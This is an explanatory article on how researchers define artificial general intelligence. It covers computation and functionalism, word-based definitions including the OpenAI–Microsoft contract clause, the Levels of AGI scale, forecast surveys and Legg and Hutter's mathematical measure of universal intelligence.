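# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether a computer could have the same kind of intelligence as humans

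## Background: general intelligence, computation and physical material

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with broad, human-like cognitive ability. Most computer programs do one kind of thing, such as playing chess or filtering spam. An AGI would handle the range of mental tasks that people do, including ones its makers did not foresee. Researchers roughly agree on this, but they disagree about how broad the ability must be, how to measure it, and whether such a system already exists. One definition, the human-task standard, requires a system that can do any mental task a human can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists others based on economically valuable work or on competence in most human professions.

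A computer might be able to have the same kind of intelligence as a human, or that kind of intelligence might need a living brain. The answer depends on whether one compares behaviour or inner workings. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes to the question in its title, arguing mainly from what AI systems can do. It concludes that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist now, as quoted by Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A reader could accept all of the evidence about what these systems can do and still deny that they think as people do.

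### Three readings of "the same kind"

Two systems have the same performance if they do the same tasks about equally well. They have the same learning ability if they pick up new tasks about equally well, given similar instruction and practice. They have the same mechanism if they work in the same way inside.

A machine can match a person's performance at a task without sharing the person's mechanism or ability to learn. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a chess match against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, so its performance at chess at least matched his. Deep Blue searched more than a hundred million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had built and tuned. Kasparov considered a tiny fraction of that number and relied on judgement formed over thousands of games. Deep Blue also fell far short of him as a learner. Its engineers could adjust the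 scoring formula between games, but no amount of chess would have taught the machine to play draughts. Conversely, a person who has never seen a chessboard has much the same kind of brain as Kasparov but would lose to him in minutes.

Which reading matters depends on why someone is asking. An employer who wonders whether a machine can replace an accountant needs to know about its performance, and perhaps about its ability to learn if accounting rules change often. A neuroscientist who wants a model of the brain needs to know about its mechanism. A machine may or may not have to copy human mechanisms to reach human performance, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats this as an empirical question that a definition of AGI should leave open. The paper discusses a well-known answer from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argues that building human-like processes into AI tends to work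 less well than using general methods that improve as computing power grows. If Sutton is right, machines may come to match people at a growing number of tasks while becoming less like them in how they work.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of exact instructions that leads to a result without requiring judgement from whoever follows it. Logicians use a stricter notion, the effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method has a finite number of exact instructions, reaches its result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, and needs no insight or ingenuity. A person must also be able to carry it out with only pencil and paper, at least in principle.

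The British mathematician Alan Turing gave this notion a precise form in 1936, when "computer" was still a job title. He analysed how a clerk calculates by rote. The clerk reads and writes a limited set of symbols on squared paper, can see only a limited number of squares at once, and is always in one of a finite number of relevant states of mind. The symbols in view and the clerk's current state of mind determine what the clerk does next.

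Turing's imaginary machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. One rule might be that if the machine is in state 3 and the square holds a 1, it erases the 1, moves one square to the left and goes into state 5. A Turing machine is the mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory and time. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. An ordinary computer is a finite version of the universal machine, which is why one laptop can run both a chess program and a spreadsheet.

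The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim through a different formal system. People usually support the thesis with Turing's analysis of the clerk and the fact that several very different attempts to define "effective" gave exactly the same set of mathematical functions. There are well-defined problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every Turing machine and every input, whether that machine will eventually stop.

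The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can work out by rote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Church's and Turing's arguments for it do not support any claim about brains or other physical systems. People often take the thesis to show more than this. The philosopher John Searle, for example, wrote in 1992 that it follows trivially from the thesis that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. His inference needs an extra premise about physics, such as that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. (The premise mentions accuracy because many physical quantities seem to vary continuously, and a digital machine can only approximate them.) Whether this premise is true is an open question. In 1981 the mathematicians Pour-El and Richards described a wave that starts from computable conditions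 and develops in a way that would falsify it, but nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. The premise may well hold for brains, but support for it has to come from physics and neuroscience rather than the theory of computation.

### Possible in principle, feasible in practice

A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so proving that it can perform a task shows that the task is possible in principle. Whether the task is feasible in practice depends on how much time, memory and energy a real machine would need.

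For example, in logic, a formula built from true-or-false statements is a tautology if it is true for every combination of their truth values. One can test this by writing out a table with a row for each combination. Three statements need 2³ = 8 rows. Thirty need 2³⁰, a little over a billion, which a fast computer can check. Three hundred need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The method is still correct for a formula of that size, but no machine will ever finish the table.

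However, a task can be feasible even when one method of doing it is not. Programs that use cleverer searches settle many formulas with thousands of basic statements, although nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. Similarly, if simulating a brain molecule by molecule required too much computation to be practical, that would rule out one way to produce human-like intelligence in a computer. A coarser simulation, or a system that did not imitate the brain at all, might still succeed.

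Computer scientists have a stronger, more practical version of the Church–Turing thesis. It holds that if some device solves a problem of size *n* in time *T(n)*, a Turing machine can solve it in time *T(n)ᵏ*, for some fixed power *k*. If so, changing the hardware never increases the running time beyond a fixed power of the original, but the increase can still be large. With *k* = 3, a million steps become a million million million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also classes this claim as an empirical hypothesis, which quantum computers may turn out to violate.

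### Neural networks, language models and evolution

Developers trained today's leading AI systems instead of writing rules for how they should respond. These systems are artificial neural networks, which are large formulas laid out in layers of simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer.

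Gradient descent is the usual way of finding good weights. The training program runs the network on some examples and measures how wrong the outputs are, which gives a single number, the loss *L*. It then works out, for every weight *w*, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, ∂*L*/∂*w*. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

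*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. After many repetitions, the network may do well on examples it was not trained on.

A large language model is a neural network trained in this way on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce a reply, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text so far, and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and with rewards for results such as correct solutions. The resulting model can perform a very broad range of tasks. Its ability to learn is harder to compare with a person's, because it has gone through far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a conversation. The limits on Turing machines still apply to a trained network, even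 though no programmer wrote its rules, because training and running it are both arithmetic that a clerk could do with enough paper and time.

Natural selection produced human brains without a programmer or training data. Organisms vary, and their offspring inherit some of the variations. Inherited variations that lead organisms to leave more offspring become more common over generations. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that works in a similar way. It varies candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and repeats. For example, if an engineer wants a four-legged robot to walk, each candidate can be a list of numbers that controls the joints. The program tries a hundred lists in simulation, scores each by the distance the robot covers, keeps the best ten, makes altered copies of them, and repeats the process.

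The scoring rule is called the fitness function, and it is the main difference between evolutionary algorithms and natural evolution. The engineer chose to score distance, whereas nobody sets a score in nature, and what helps an organism reproduce can change as its rivals, prey and parasites change. Evolutionary algorithms also differ from gradient descent in that they need only a score for each candidate, not a calculation of how each number should change. They can therefore work on designs for which no gradient exists, but they often need a very large number of trials.

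### Minds and materials

Philosophers use the word "substrate" for the physical material a process runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips. Substrate independence is the claim that thinking does not depend on any particular kind of physical material.

The claim draws much of its support from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role rather than by what it is made of. In a simplified example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce distress, wincing, and a wish to be rid of it. On this view, any creature with a state in that role is in pain, whatever its body is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares mental states to mousetraps, because anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap.

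Multiple realizability is the possibility that the same kind of mental state occurs in physically different systems. Memory is the usual example. Humans form memories with the help of the hippocampus, while bees use structures called mushroom bodies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that silicon chips might one day serve the same function. Hilary Putnam based a famous argument on such cases in the 1960s.

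These claims are easy to confuse. Human and bee memory both run on nerve cells, so even if they worked identically, that would be little evidence about silicon. Functionalism also leaves open which materials can fill a given role. Anything that catches mice is a mousetrap, for example, but a mousetrap can't be made of smoke. A functionalist could consistently think that only something very like living tissue can do everything neurons do, or that other materials could do it in principle but not in practice.

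Functionalism is also stricter than a test of behaviour, since a causal role includes relations among internal states. For example, one program might add numbers up to 100 by looking up each sum in a stored table, while another adds digit by digit and carries. They give identical answers, but their internal states play different roles, and only the second program could add larger numbers without a bigger table. A functionalist who cares about mechanism would count them as different. If the second program runs on two computers with different hardware, the physical events differ but the causal organisation is the same, so anyone who claims that two systems share a mechanism has to specify the level of detail.

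### Intelligence and consciousness

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems, reach goals and learn. A system is conscious if there is something it feels like to be that system. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes much the same distinction in Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?*, and in a talk that the University of Sussex reported in *Conscious machines?*, he said, "You don't have to be smart to suffer."

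Arguments about consciousness therefore need not carry over to intelligence. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough for it. Even if he is right, a computer could still prove theorems, run a company and learn new trades as quickly as a person does, without feeling anything. And if a machine passed every test of ability, that would not show that it feels anything.

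The two subjects overlap when someone claims that a particular ability, such as understanding a sentence, requires experience. That claim needs its own defence. They also overlap in the literature on functionalism, where the standard example of a mental state is pain, which is a feeling. An objector who shows that a causal role leaves out how pain feels has raised a problem for functionalism about feelings. Functionalism about memory or planning could still be true, since it is far less obvious that remembering a route or planning a journey has to feel like anything.

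## How researchers have defined artificial general intelligence in words

Researchers proposed tests for human-like intelligence in machines decades before anyone used the term "artificial general intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague and replaced it with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms and has to work out which is which. (In Turing's first description, a man and a woman play, with the man trying to pass as the woman, and a machine then takes the man's part.) Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions.

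Turing chose conversation because an interrogator can bring up almost any subject, so a machine that had only learned chess or arithmetic would soon lose. He also accepted that losing the game proves little, because a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it could not pass for a person. A machine that multiplied two long numbers instantly would be easy to spot, so Turing expected a good player to make deliberate mistakes.

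In the same paper, Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Similarly, some later definitions of AGI set a standard for what a system can do, and others for how well it can learn.

### Gubrud, Legg and Goertzel

Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, in a paper about nanotechnology and international security. He described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" (quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The systems also had to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and to be usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The requirement for complexity and speed, unlike the others, concerns the machine itself rather than what it does, so a simple or slow machine could fail Gubrud's description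 even if it did every job.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing about Gubrud's paper. He suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title of a book that he and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. This account is partly Legg's own, since he co-wrote the paper by Burnell and colleagues. The book describes AGI as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to handle problems that "they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

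Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 description does not mention human beings. Gubrud had compared machines with the human brain and with human workers, and most later definitions also use people as the standard. A machine could meet the 2007 description while being very bad at things that every child can do, provided that it could learn to solve enough other problems. The description also has no clear threshold, since "reasonable degree" and "variety" could mean a little or a lot.

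### Doing tasks and learning them

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's game with what he called the employment test. A machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do, and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. Unlike Turing's game, the test does not involve deception, because a machine can do a job without seeming human.

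Engineers could in principle pass the employment test by writing a separate program for each of thousands of jobs, but none of the programs would be general. Nilsson therefore argued for building a single general-purpose system that people could teach to do any of the jobs.

Other task-based definitions differ in how many tasks they include and whose performance they use for comparison. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, gives two. The first requires a system to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The second requires it to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A system that matched an average translator, bookkeeper and paralegal could have made good progress towards meeting the first definition but still be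 far from meeting the second.

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. He rejects defining it by a list of tasks. "Insufficient" means that the system has a fixed amount of processing power, that new problems can arrive at any moment and may need an answer by a deadline, and that the problems can be about anything. An emergency doctor works under all of these conditions, since she cannot run every test or wait for complete information, and her next patient may have a condition she has never seen.

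By Wang's definition, a program that follows a fixed procedure is not intelligent, however difficult the problem it solves. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any mathematician, but it has complete instructions for every sum and never changes its method. A clumsy robot that found its way around an unfamiliar house and got better at it each day would be more intelligent in Wang's sense. Legg and Marcus Hutter, and later François Chollet, also moved away from lists of tasks and defined intelligence mathematically.

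A definition that requires a system to perform every mental task that humans can do also requires it to be able to learn, because learning a trade is one of those tasks. A definition that covers only "most" tasks might not require this, since learning may be among the tasks left out.

### Economic output and the OpenAI contract

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition resembles Nilsson's employment test, but it also requires the systems to work with little supervision and do better than people.

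The definition is hard to apply, partly because "most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. Much valuable work is physical, such as nursing and building, and the Charter does not exclude it. Fortune (2025) nevertheless paraphrases the definition as covering cognitive tasks, which would let a system qualify without being able to do physical work. The set of valuable work also changes with prices. If software made translation almost free, translation would become a smaller part of the economy, and a system's ability to translate would count for less.

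These ambiguities mattered because OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, put AGI into a contract. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies' 2019 agreement became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defined AGI in almost exactly the Charter's words, according to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

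In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a sum of money to the definition of AGI. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That figure came from OpenAI's limit on how much those investors could earn, which has no obvious connection with intelligence. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report differently, with the profits as an extra condition on top of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. On that reading, a system that earned the money by doing one thing extremely well would not qualify.

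The companies also changed who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could originally declare this, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so too early. The agreement OpenAI (2025) announced that October required an independent expert panel to verify any such declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner. But if the panel confirmed AGI, that could end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods.

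That arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the expert panel has gone, which would follow if it had nothing left to verify. Fixed dates replaced the companies' earlier tests for AGI, which had relied on the Charter's wording, a sum of money and a panel of experts.

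By then OpenAI had begun to describe AGI less as a threshold. In a March 2025 post, which The Decoder quotes, it wrote that it had once seen AGI as a sudden change but now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". That August, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". The large laboratories' safety rules mostly don't rely on the term. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie extra precautions to specific dangerous capabilities, for example in cybersecurity or biology, and a system could have one of these without being generally intelligent.

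### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. *Levels of AGI* rates a system on how well it does tasks compared with people (performance) and how wide a range of tasks it can do (generality). A narrow system does one task or a clearly limited set, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

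| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow systems, as rated in 2023 | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
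| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, a system has to write at least as well as half of the adults who are fluent and literate in English. To be Competent at programming, it has to match the median programmer, who programs far better than the median adult.

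A general system's level depends on how well it does most tasks. It could be Competent overall while playing chess better than anyone and failing at a few things that most people find easy. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI came closest to what earlier writers had meant by "AGI". They rated autonomy separately, on a scale from a tool under a person's control to an agent that works by itself.

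The grid helps with a common confusion, in which two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is AGI may agree that it is general but disagree about how good it has to be. However, "most tasks" still requires a list of tasks, and the result depends on what is on the list and on which people the system is compared with. In their 2026 framework, which builds on the levels, Burnell and colleagues compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which makes the median much easier to reach in specialised skills.

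### One system under several definitions

Suppose a system writes code better than 99 per cent of professional programmers but is not especially good at anything else. Its makers earn billions of dollars a year by renting it out. It can learn the conventions of an unfamiliar project during a working day, but by the next morning it has lost everything it learned.

Under the human-task standard this system is not AGI, because it cannot learn a colleague's name on Monday and use it on Tuesday, as an office worker can. It also falls short of Gubrud's description, which requires a system to be useful almost everywhere, and of the OpenAI Charter's, because programming is only a small part of economically valuable work. In *Levels of AGI* it would be a narrow system at the Virtuoso level, alongside Deep Blue. Under Nilsson's employment test it would get credit for programming jobs, at least those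 that do not depend on remembering the previous week's work. Its poor memory would not matter much in Turing's imitation game, which takes one sitting, but it would probably lose because it could not talk well about subjects other than programming.

The definitions based on learning are harder to apply. The system learns to solve problems that are new to it, and Goertzel and Pennachin's description does not specify how long the learning must last. But their description requires a variety of contexts, which a system that only learns about code would struggle to meet. Wang treats intelligence as a matter of degree, and he would have reason to rate the system low because it adapts within each day but never from one day to the next.

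This system could qualify as AGI only under the profit criterion. If it could earn the $100 billion, it would meet the version Willison quotes, regardless of its memory. It would still fail the version in The Decoder's summary, which also requires it to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

Now suppose the system can also keep accounts, draft contracts, answer customers and design bridges better than most people in those jobs, but still forgets everything overnight. It might now qualify under the Charter, especially if one leaves out physical work, but it still does not meet the human-task standard. Its makers could try to fix the forgetting by giving it a file of notes to reread each morning. Burnell and colleagues would test the system together with the file, since they propose to evaluate systems with all their built-in tools. Someone who thinks learning has to change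 the system itself might disagree.

### How wording changes forecasts

Small changes in a definition can move AI researchers' forecasts by decades. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when full automation of labour would be possible, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

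The 69-year gap is strange because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines can do every task a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, little seems to remain of the surgeon's job. Full automation should become possible at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier, because people also do many tasks that nobody pays for. AI Impacts had told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway. Others may have found it easier to imagine a machine doing every task than a machine replacing a particular nurse or judge.

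The gap was wider in the 2022 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (mostly drafted by language models and checked by people) reports that this survey gave 2164 for full automation. The date for high-level machine intelligence was 2060, which is 104 years sooner. In the 2023 survey, the date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation had moved much further. As forecasts, these dates are now only of historical interest, but they show how unreliable it is to quote a survey's date for "AGI" without its definition. Even "high-level machine intelligence" has had more than one meaning. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the phrase for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard than doing every task better.

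The RAND publication also found that how a question is asked can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Respondents may have different events in mind. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 may mean one system in a laboratory, while an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 is thinking about its use across the economy, so both could be right. But better definitions would remove only part of the disagreement, because people who agree on a definition, work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

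### Whether researchers could agree on a definition

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that researchers' disagreement about what AGI means is unlikely to end as the field matures, unlike chemists' early disagreement about what an element was, which later discoveries settled. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to art and democracy, which the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts in the 1950s. People who understand these words still disagree about how to apply them, because calling something art or a democracy partly expresses approval of it.

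"Intelligence" shares several features with Gallie's examples. It is a term of praise, people can rank its many components differently, and new cases can change how they use it. People also know that others use the word differently. Two people might agree on every test result for the coding system described above and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because one admires skill and the other admires the ability to learn.

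Gallie set further conditions for an essentially contested concept, and Aguilera Briones does not claim that AGI meets them all. One is that the parties to the dispute recognise a common example that they are all trying to live up to. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate, but Wang and Goertzel do not define their subject by comparison with humans. Some of these researchers may be talking about different things, in which case they could end the argument by using different words. If one person means "can do most jobs" and another means "can learn anything", they can give different answers about the same machine without contradicting each other.

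People can choose a definition for a particular purpose. Aguilera Briones borrows this idea from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that people could replace a vague everyday concept with a more exact one and judge the replacement by its usefulness. Forecasters need a definition tied to trends they can measure. A regulator who wants early warning of danger might choose one that is easy to meet, since a false alarm may do less harm than a missed threat. A court or a panel needs one that independent people would apply in the same way, and it matters who wrote the definition and who profits from the verdict. By that standard the original contract was badly designed, because it let OpenAI decide a question in which the company had a large financial interest.

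The reply seems right, since nobody needs to discover the true meaning of AGI to test whether a system can do the work of a median accountant. But a definition that suits one purpose can mislead when people use it for another. Systems that meet the OpenAI Charter's definition can do most economically valuable work, but they may not learn as people do. Most of these definitions also don't cover how a system works. Burnell and colleagues, like Morris and colleagues, deliberately describe only what a system can do.

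## Mathematical definitions of general intelligence

Phrases like "most" tasks or learning to a "reasonable degree" are open to dispute. A mathematical definition has to specify which tasks count, how much each one counts, and what doing well means. Shane Legg, one of the people who came up with the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed such a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from ten definitions by psychologists and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then gave each part of the sentence a mathematical meaning.

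### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. On each turn, the environment produces an observation and a numerical reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. It can learn a task from rewards without an explanation in words, just as a dog can learn a trick from treats.

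In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, a good player notices after a while and switches to two. The player doesn't know at the start whether the coins are biased, so doing well in both cases requires learning.

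An agent's success in an environment is measured by *V*, the total reward it can expect there. Which agent does better can depend on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds the first has about 900 and the second has 936. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to depend on a chosen cut-off, so they only admit environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. For example, the coin game could offer 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head then has *V* = 1/2.

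### Counting simple environments for more

Legg and Hutter include every environment that a Turing machine can simulate, including ones that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight, because the weights would add up to either zero or infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short loop can print it. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition requires a choice of universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. An environment's weight is 2 to the power of −*K*, so each extra bit halves the weight.

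The justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same first four terms, but its fifth term is 58. 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that preferring simple explanations is part of what people mean by intelligence.

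The universal intelligence of an agent *π*, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *μ* stands for a computable environment, and Σ means adding up over all such environments. The amount added for each environment is the total reward that the agent can expect there, multiplied by two to the power of minus the length of the environment's shortest program.

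### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the agent has to press two buttons alternately. The second is the coin game, and the third is a board game. The specialist plays the board game perfectly and does almost nothing else, while the generalist is fairly good at everything. (Real games need much longer programs than these.)

| Environment | *K* on the first machine | Weight | Specialist's *V* | Generalist's *V* | *K* on the second machine | Weight |
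|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5 bits | 1/32 |
| Coin game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| Board game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2 bits | 1/4 |

On the first machine, the specialist scores 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/32, which is about 0.07. The generalist scores 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 + 0.4 × 1/32, or about 0.24. Legg and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about Deep Blue. They compare it with a very simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought the highest reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. The simple program would lose every game of chess but has the higher universal intelligence, because it can exploit easy patterns in almost any environment.

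Legg and Hutter suggest that a person might not score very high on their measure, Υ, compared with some learning algorithms. A human should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. A high Υ would therefore not by itself make a machine's intelligence human-like.

### Changing the reference machine

The second machine in the table has a built-in command for the board game and needs longer instructions for alternating buttons. The agents behave as before, but the specialist now scores about 0.27 and the generalist about 0.19, which reverses their ranking.

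Changing machines can only alter *K* by a limited amount. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translator program, so the shortest program on the new machine is never longer than the old one plus the translator. For most uses of *K*, a few hundred extra bits hardly matter in a program of a billion. But Υ has *K* in an exponent, so a difference of 3 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 8, and a difference of 20 bits by a factor of about a million.

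Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter worked out how large the effect could be, using a closely related version of the measure. Their test case was AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had designed. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. It gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does.

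With other reference machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Given AIXI's first action, one can choose a reference machine that puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on a single environment. That environment never gives any reward if the agent starts with AIXI's action, and gives full reward forever if it starts with any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost the maximum.

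No agent would rank above another under a definition without weights that required the more intelligent agent to do at least as well in every environment and better in some. Wherever two agents first choose differently, one environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another environment does the reverse.

These reference machines were chosen to prove a point, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require that the machine need only a short translator to run on an ordinary computer, but then someone has to choose the ordinary computer. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily they imitate one another, and found that none exists. A large difference in Υ would probably remain under any sensible choice of machine, but a small one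 means little.

### Why nobody can compute it exactly

Even with a fixed reference machine, no program can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. A search can keep finding shorter programs for an environment, but it can't always confirm that one is the shortest. To confirm that a 100-bit program is the shortest, for example, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and because of the halting problem there is no general way to determine which of those will ever finish.

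In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and propose an approximation. Legg and Hutter had suggested testing an agent on a large random sample of environments. They did not regard the inability to compute the measure exactly as a flaw in the definition. The mathematical definition of a random sequence has a similar limitation, because it requires that the sequence have no significant regularity, and no finite set of tests can check for every regularity.

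José Hernández-Orallo had already developed a related test that could be used in practice. His C-Test replaces *K* with a measure of complexity that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. In one question, the task is to find the next letter after a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because two sequences alternate: a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. Hernández-Orallo ensured that each question had one answer much simpler than the alternatives, which also makes the results less sensitive to the reference machine. But people or programs only complete patterns in the C-Test, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted to test agents whose actions change what happens next.

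### The no-free-lunch theorem

Giving more weight to simple environments needs a defence, because without some such preference no way of learning is better than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready proved roughly this for search and optimisation in the 1990s, in their no-free-lunch theorem. A similar theorem applies to learning from examples.

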